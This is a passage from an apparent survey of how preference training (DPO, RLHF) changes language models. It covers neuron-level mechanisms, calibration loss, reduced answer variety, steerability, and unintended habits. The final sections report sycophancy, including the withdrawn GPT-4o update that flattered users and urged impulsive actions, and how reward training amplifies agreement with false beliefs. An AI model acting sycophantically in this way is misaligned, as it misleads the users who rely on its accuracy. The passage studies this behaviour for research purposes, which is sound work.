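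The researchers first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, and it was 94% accurate. The classifier's weights form a vector that points in the direction of toxicity. The researchers then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed the same way, and found several that raised the probability of insults or obscenities.

For the DPO stage, they generated 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia, with an ordinary continuation preferred over a toxic one in each pair. Training stopped improving the model after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss of fluency.

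The toxic neurons' vectors had barely changed. Weights throughout the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values (a value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The neurons had become less active because the internal state reaching them had shifted away from the patterns they detect. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset, and describe the toxic capability as bypassed rather than removed.

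The offset, and so the new behaviour, came from very small changes spread across many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation, so it adds its vector in reverse. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its vector by 0.01 towards toxicity, the neuron moves the internal state 0.001 away from toxicity. That is too little to notice, but 10,000 such neurons would move it by 10.

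Lee and colleagues guessed that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and scattered. The later GRPO comparison gives this idea little support, because removing the penalty made almost no difference to the number of weights that changed. But the comparison measured the number of changes rather than their size, and DPO handles β differently.

### A revision of the toxicity account

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on GPT-2 and three larger models to find how much of the improvement came from toxic neurons becoming less active. Using activation patching, they took each model from before DPO, set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell. If the toxic neurons were the main cause, changing only those should reproduce most of DPO's effect.

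The 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small changes in activation throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons shifted in a way that added less toxicity to the internal state. The others shifted the opposite way, so the overall reduction was the difference between two large, opposing totals.

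The researchers sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups. Two groups write towards toxicity and became less active, while the other two write away from it and became more active. In each pair, one group had positive activations before training and the other had negative ones. The earlier account covered only the neurons that write towards toxicity and had positive activations.

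The table gives average toxicity scores. The second-to-last row shows the effect of subtracting one fixed toxicity vector from the final internal state, with no training.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
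| One fixed vector subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and more in two models. This is less surprising given that Yang and colleagues chose only neurons that had shifted away from toxicity and left out those that had shifted towards it. The result shows that the effect is widely distributed, but the four groups are a way of sorting neurons rather than four separate mechanisms.

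The revision keeps the first study's central finding, since the neurons' vectors again barely changed in any of the four models. Both studies used the same artificial pairs, in which toxicity was the obvious difference. Ordinary preference data mix many differences at once, so training on them could have less tidy effects.

### Does DPO add a single direction?

If DPO works by shifting the internal state, the shift might be roughly the same for every prompt. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that it is. Their theory starts from the fact that, for two candidate tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is

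$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

where $h(x)$ is the final internal state and $e_y$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. As in likelihood displacement, a DPO step moves $h$ along the difference between the two vectors. Raina and colleagues propose that, over a whole dataset, these movements add up to one common direction $v$:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_{\text{before}}(x) + \alpha v$$

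Researchers trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets and recorded how the final internal state changed on prompts outside the training set. Most individual changes had a cosine similarity in the high 0.9s with the average change, so they were nearly parallel. In the upper layers, one pattern accounted for almost all the transformation. Adding a vector of this kind to the original model, without changing its weights, also improved its alignment scores up to a point, after which the text drifted from what the user had asked.

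This is compatible with the finding that DPO's weight updates have almost full rank, though the two results come from different models. Rank counts every independent pattern, however weak. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 0.01 has full rank, although the first pattern accounts for nearly all of its effect. Rounding can also raise the rank, because it sets scattered entries of an otherwise low-rank update to zero.

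The case for a single direction has several weak points. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that the vector $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$ depends on the token pair, so the equation doesn't imply a common direction when the pairs differ. For longer responses, the equation is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ. The argument also relies on an approximation that holds for small changes. Raina and colleagues trained with β = 1, a high value that keeps the policy close to the reference model, where the approximation is most likely to work.

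The common direction of nearly parallel changes can also leave out something important. If a change has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that direction, its perpendicular part is still 24% as long as the whole change. That part can differ from prompt to prompt, and it may include the adjustments that depend on context.

Tests of fixed vectors suggest that a single direction captures much of the effect in simple cases. In Yang and colleagues' table, subtracting one toxicity vector achieved 50% of DPO's reduction in toxicity for Mistral 7B, 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, 70% for GPT-2 and 94% for Gemma 2 2B. These figures could have been higher, because the vector came from a toxicity classifier rather than from the change DPO made, and because a stronger subtraction would have lowered toxicity further, with some loss of fluency.

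How well a single direction captures the effect of training probably depends on what the training is meant to change. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small adapters on a model's attention layers, so that the same weights could shift the internal state differently depending on the context. For 150 concepts and six models, they compared the average shift with a fixed direction estimated by a standard method. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, but less well for changes that depend on context, such as how an argument is framed. The researchers acknowledge that low agreement rules out only the direction they tested, and another might have fitted better.

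Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models how to behave and not what to believe. Their measurements and the toxicity studies are consistent with DPO leaving most of the earlier computation in place. But a nearly uniform shift in activations doesn't show whether a model's beliefs have changed. Finding that out would require testing its answers or reasoning in new situations.

### Style and formatting features

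A direction found by averaging has no label, so it doesn't show what the model has learned to favour. One way to find out is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers can often name a feature, such as flattery or computer code, from the text on which it is active.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, limited preference training to adjusting such features. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a small adapter at one layer, using SimPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The adapter turned individual features up or down based on the model's internal state. They then used a language model to sort the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty,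 and "style" features concerned punctuation, lists and other formatting.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style features, share of active features before training | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| Relative change with the adapter | +155% | +256% |
| Alignment features, share before training | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Relative change with the adapter | −44% | −54% |

In the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, style features rose from about a fifth of all active features to about half. A feature can be active without affecting the result, so the researchers also switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the preference loss. Training had lowered this model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Without the changes to style features, it rose to 5.12, undoing 58% of the improvement. Without the changes to alignment features, it rose only to 2.63, undoing about 1%. In the 9-billion-parameter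 model, switching off the changes to style features undid 21% of the improvement, compared with 6% for alignment features.

The preference objective thus depended more on formatting than on ideas such as honesty, especially in the smaller model. This fits the evidence that reward models respond to length and layout, and it suggests that models trained with DPO-style losses learn the same cues directly from the preference pairs. This result does not show that the models became less honest. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA rose slightly, from 61.0 to 62.1, even though its alignment features made up a smaller share of the total.

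Ferrao and colleagues also replaced the adapter with fixed steering vectors, which lowered the preference loss much less. This is further evidence that preference training does more than add one constant shift, at least when the data cover many kinds of request.

The main uncertainty is how closely the adapter resembles ordinary training, which changes weights in every layer. With the adapter, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics fell from 75.7 to 0, whereas a fully trained SimPO version scored 77.8. The adapter clearly satisfied the preferences in a different way, and may have relied on style more than full training does. The automatic labels were also imperfect, and their correlation with human labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Stronger evidence would come from decomposing a fully trained model, for instance with crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two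 models.

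## Which abilities and how much variety does the model lose?

A model trained with RLHF or DPO can do worse than the model it started from, even though much of the network's earlier computation remains in place. Researchers have measured losses in benchmark scores, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the variety of its answers, and its ability to argue from a requested viewpoint.

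### Benchmark scores

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO alone, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". The table gives their results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU measure how much the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
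|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, picking the plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a conclusion follows from a passage (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

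Scores on the first three tests fell most at the PPO stage. The SFT column shows only roughly which stage caused the falls, because PPO started from a different SFT run, with fewer passes through the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.

The remedy was to keep rehearsing the old task. At each update, the training program added a second gradient, which raised the log-probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data:

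$$J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The weight γ was 27.8, and the program used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as the earlier ones. Scores recovered fully on SQuAD v2 and HellaSwag and partly on DROP and translation (last column). Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 with SFT and 13.1 with PPO, and the pretraining text raised it only to 15.2.

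A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, with GPT-3 as the reference model. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP still did not fully recover, probably because the penalty covers only the training prompts, which looked little like these tests.

Such losses still occur when developers add DPO to a finished chat model. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, then averaged the models' scores on five tests of general knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics.

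| Preference pairs used | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 81.5 |
| All | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| A random 5% | 75.8 | 80.8 |
| A selected 5% | 75.9 | 81.4 |

The selection method favours pairs of responses that are similar in length and to which the starting model assigns about the same probability per token. It also avoids pairs whose vocabulary resembles that of the general tests. In a separate test on Llama, the researchers split the data into fifths by how strongly the model already favoured one response. Training on the most lopsided fifth lowered general test scores by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the most balanced fifth. The model also learned less about people's preferences from the most lopsided fifth.

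For Llama, though, most of the benefit in the table came from training on less data, since a random 5% did almost as well as the selected 5%. Llama did learn the preferences better from the selected pairs, giving the preferred response the higher probability in 56% of held-out pairs, compared with 52% after training on the random sample and 54% after training on the full dataset.

An average score can hide losses. If a model forgets the answers to 5 questions in 100 and learns the answers to 5 others, its score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) therefore counted the questions that each model answered correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards, and the reverse. When SFT or reinforcement learning started from a base model, gains in mathematics and logic were moderate to large, and forgetting was low to moderate. Averaging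 the weights of different versions of a model, a popular remedy, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Post-trained models also get worse at predicting text, the task the base model was trained for. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measured models' perplexity on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. It rose from 9.9 for Llama 2 7B to 13.9 for its chat version, and from 9.8 for OLMo 2 7B to 12.8 for its DPO version. For comparison, using a 13-billion-parameter base model instead of a 7-billion one lowers perplexity by only about 1. But developers have little need for a chatbot to continue web pages, and the chat models were better at predicting some kinds of dialogue, so this change is partly what the developers wanted.

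### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.6, and six in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, here 0.15. Calibration matters because people and programs can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

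Training for reward tends to damage calibration because it favours the most likely answer too strongly. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. The optimal probabilities under SFT on the correct answers are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, which are perfectly calibrated. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.99, though A is still right only 70% of the time.

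OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the loss of calibration widely known. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's results showed that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper also attributes the problem to benchmark scoring. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Reward models that mark down hedged answers also encourage guessing.

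The effect is large in recent open models. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence in its answer by the typical probability per token. The "wrong" columns, calculated from their counts, give the share of errors among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

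| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Wrong when confident, base | Wrong when confident, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors grew by a factor of 10 to 35. It grew partly because the tuned models are confident more often, including when they are right. The error rates in the table, which account for this, still rose by a factor of 3 to 10.

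Sampling several answers to the same question doesn't catch most of these errors. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had got confidently wrong, the model repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. A measure of disagreement between samples distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well for base models, but was close to random guessing for tuned ones.

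The overconfidence depends heavily on the format of the prompt. The paper attributes most of the increase to the changed weights rather than to the chat template, the fixed formatting around each message, but its own figures give less support to this. In a separate test, the base version of Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors, while the tuned version made 637 with the template and 108 without it. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 49% for Mistral 7B. The weights are still the underlying cause, because the template has this effect only after training has taught the model to respond to it.

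To find the stage responsible, Huang and colleagues followed one Llama 3.1 model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. SFT narrowed the choice of the first token, and preference training then widened the gap between the top answer and the alternatives. They propose a version of DPO that limits this gap. Over several passes through the data, models trained with it made up to 35% (850) fewer confident errors than with standard DPO. On those figures, about 1,560 errors remained, while the Mistral base model made only 97 in the main test.

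SFT can also help restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models, whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. On tasks with written answers, it used the models' own correct solutions as examples. This SFT gave an average ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for further reinforcement learning, and DPO behaved similarly to reinforcement learning. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that SFT narrowed the Llama model's choices, because the effect of SFT probably depends on whether its examples reflect what the model knows.

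Another repair corrects the trained model's stated confidence without changing its answers. *DiCal* (2026) does this using the pretrained model as a guide, and it works almost as well as a correction fitted on labelled answers.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has the same problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were already overconfident on competition mathematics, with an expected calibration error above 0.3, and that this training made it worse. But a single calibration score can miss a usable signal, because the result depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning, but its confidence after a full chain of reasoning was the best guide, among the methods compared, to which answers to trust.

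### Less varied answers

In 2023 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers less varied, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. The KL-regularised objective can itself favour a narrow set of answers, but later work suggests that much of the loss of variety occurs before preference training.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the published versions of Olmo 3 7B from each training stage. For 15 tasks, they drew 16 responses to each prompt and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. "Think" is the reasoning version of the model, and "Instruct" answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

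| | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's SFT data consisted of 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, which probably explains the steep first drop in variety. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and then trained on data from more sources, which restored some of the variety before DPO removed it again. The amount of variety DPO removed therefore depended on how much SFT had left. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

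The remaining sameness is easy to miss because it is in the content rather than the wording. On story prompts, the Think model used a more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were much more alike in meaning.

The effect of the reinforcement learning stage is less consistent. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), the responses of the older OLMo 2 7B became less varied at all three stages, including RLVR. The study measured variety by how unlikely a language model rated each new response, given the earlier ones.

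The loss of variety can also spread from questions the model has solved to ones it hasn't. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even to questions the model had never solved, and so had never been rewarded for. Training on the solved questions had evidently made its answers less varied in general. With the same number of samples, the trained model eventually solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did.

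#### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a prompting method called verbalized sampling in 2025, trace part of the loss to the people who compare responses. If raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar, the reward includes a bonus for responses that a language model already finds likely. With α as the size of this bias, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

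and the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta}$$

A slight bias toward familiar answers can remove nearly all the variety among answers of equal quality. Suppose three answers are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without the bias, the optimal policy would keep these probabilities. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If β is 0.02, with α still at 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the first answer gets 98.5%.

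This explanation applies only to stages that learn from preferences, so it cannot account for what the model loses during SFT. It also fits Olmo 3 poorly, because people did not choose between the responses in most of its DPO pairs. However, an AI judge may have a similar bias.

Verbalized sampling asks the model to write several possible answers along with their probabilities. The idea is that the trained model can still describe a range of answers that it would rarely give by default. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss alone. However, the remedy they tested was to make the reasoning model answer without its chain of thought, which lowered accuracy and did not bring back variety. This result provides little evidence about whether prompts that ask for variety directly would work. The researchers suggest drawing SFT data from more models and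 changing the training objective.

#### When less variety is the aim

A model that stops giving wrong answers will give fewer different answers. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The remaining share was 38% on another programming set, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with checkable rules.

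Even a real loss of variety may be worth accepting. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56%, and the Think model's by only 0.4 points, from 93%, so Think was still well ahead. The loss matters more when someone can check many attempts and keep the best. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first try (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer within 16 tries (95.7% against 98.2%).

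The defence is weakest where there is no single right answer. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. In creative writing, the number of effectively different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, but it compared individual stories, so it could not penalise a model for repeatedly writing similar ones.

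### Arguing the other side

A narrow default need not be a problem if users can override it. For example, a model might suggest a recipe with meat by default but switch when the user says she is vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one side of a disagreement also damages its ability to switch, which they call steerability.

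The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six such contrasts, including individual versus group goals. For each contrast, the researchers trained one copy of the model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs. They kept about half the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

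Each test question came in three forms. In the first, the model chose an answer without guidance, which showed its default. In the second, it had to answer according to one side's principle, and it passed only if it could do so for both sides. In the third, it had to pick the answer that matched a given principle, which tested whether it recognised both views. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions.

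| | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

SFT had the same general effect on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. The losses on work and family questions were as large as those on topics in the training data. When a model failed to follow the other side, it usually also failed to recognise that side's answer, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

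For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the one-sided models only on questions about which answer matches which principle. Both abilities returned after a few updates, while the default mostly stayed where the first training had put it. This quick recovery suggests that the one-sided training made knowledge of the other view hard to reach rather than erasing it. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Recognition training also left about 13% of the models' free-text answers malformed, and 79% in one run.

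The loss was much smaller when models wrote answers in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When told to argue against the trained side, Llama scored 6.3 before SFT and 5.1 afterwards. At one point in training, the models chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question whatever the instruction, but their written answers still leaned towards the requested side. The near-total loss in the table is therefore partly specific to the format the models were trained in.

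DPO and RLHF also reduced steerability, the model's ability to switch sides. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model did preserve steerability, which stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. Here β is the penalty's weight. Dierking and colleagues define it as the inverse, so their values have been converted.

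With RLHF on Llama, a smaller β again made steerability fall faster on multiple-choice questions. In free text, steerability also fell during training, but a larger β did not help. The model scored 4.3 at β = 0.1 and 5.4 at β = 0.001. About a third of the answers were malformed at both settings, so this comparison is unreliable.

Disagreement among raters offered little protection. The researchers trained reward models on data in which 25% of the labels opposed the majority. At the smallest β, the policy chose the majority's side by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels. When 45% of the labels opposed the majority, the policy still chose the majority's side 70% of the time.

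Developers normally train on many values at once, so their models should lose less than these deliberately one-sided ones. The loss was smaller in a second experiment, which used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two abilities do not always decline together. Dierking and colleagues also cite some evidence from released models. Sorensen and colleagues found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

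Recognition training repairs steerability but leaves the one-sided default. To change the default as well, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is how often the policy's answers take each side, $q$ is the mix the developer wants, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce one side 99% of the time and the developer wants an even split. At the optimum, the model produces that side 91% of the time if λ equals β, and 61% of the time if λ is nine times β. In two early tests on a Llama 3 8B model, this method taught the model to favour one side of a rewarded contrast while moving its answers on another contrast closer to the chosen mix.

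## Which habits does the model pick up that nobody intended?

Preference training can also teach a model habits that its developers didn't intend. Overuse of a particular word is easy to count, but a habit such as agreeing too readily with the user is harder to measure and to trace to a particular stage of training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. It does not give the starting frequencies, and the company was not alarmed at the time.

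A clue to the cause emerged with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with those words. Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in responses written without them. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. If they tripled from 100 to 300 per 10,000 responses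 with the instructions, they might rise from 1 to 3 per 10,000 without the instructions.

The habit could have spread in two ways. First, the same weights handle every prompt, so training that favours a word after one prompt can make it more likely after others. Second, developers reuse some of their models' responses as SFT examples. A rewarded habit appears in more of those responses, and training on them makes it more common still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

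OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

The score comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, so the habit did not come only from credit spreading to tokens that the reward ignored. It is less certain why the habit spread, because OpenAI does not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward or without the recycled examples. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed, and the increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with either.

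### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's habit of putting the user's approval ahead of accuracy. A sycophantic model may endorse a false belief, praise weak work or drop a correct answer when the user objects. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants in 2023, across a range of writing tasks. They also found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the 2023 study showed that optimising against a reward model sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

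In the best-known case, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a made-up example, suppose the main reward gives an honest correction 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the correction scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, at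 0.75 to 0.60.

The update passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it, which is not surprising because the update had trained the model partly on user approval. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. As with the goblins, it published no comparison of models trained with and without the suspect reward, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

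### How a small bias in the reward grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the formula for the optimal policy to work out when training increases agreement with false beliefs. Suppose the user's message contains a false belief. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ the average over its correcting ones. The optimal policy then has

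$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

The table applies this to a reward model that scores every agreeing response 0.1 higher than every correcting one.

| β | Agreement if the model starts at 20% | Agreement if it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.27% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 13% |

Training therefore amplifies a tendency the starting model already has, so a model that never agrees with the false belief will not learn to do so from this process alone.

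When β is small, the average score of agreeing responses can be a poor guide to how often the model will agree after training. Suppose all corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.1, and the tenth scores 0.3, so agreement scores lower on average. At β = 1, the rate of agreement falls from 20% to 19%. At β = 0.05, it rises from 20% to 91%, because the exponential gives the rare high scores so much weight.

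The paper tested the prediction with best-of-*n* sampling. Sampling more responses made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. Public reward models favour agreement on only a minority of prompts, so sycophancy could rise or fall overall. It had risen in the one PPO-trained model that the paper compared with its SFT starting point.

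A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is $\beta \log(m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}})$, which is 0.1 in the table's example. This method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper also conjectures that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, because that person may share the false belief.

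### What the model had learned before preference training

The formula doesn't specify how sycophantic the model is when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured this in three open models whose developers had published a version from each training stage. The table gives sycophancy scores as percentages. In the first test, a user disputes the model's correct answers to mathematics and medical questions. In the second, the user states an opinion and the model has to choose a side, so a neutral model would score about 50%. The third measures excessive validation, evasive advice and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing.

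| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM 3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM 3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
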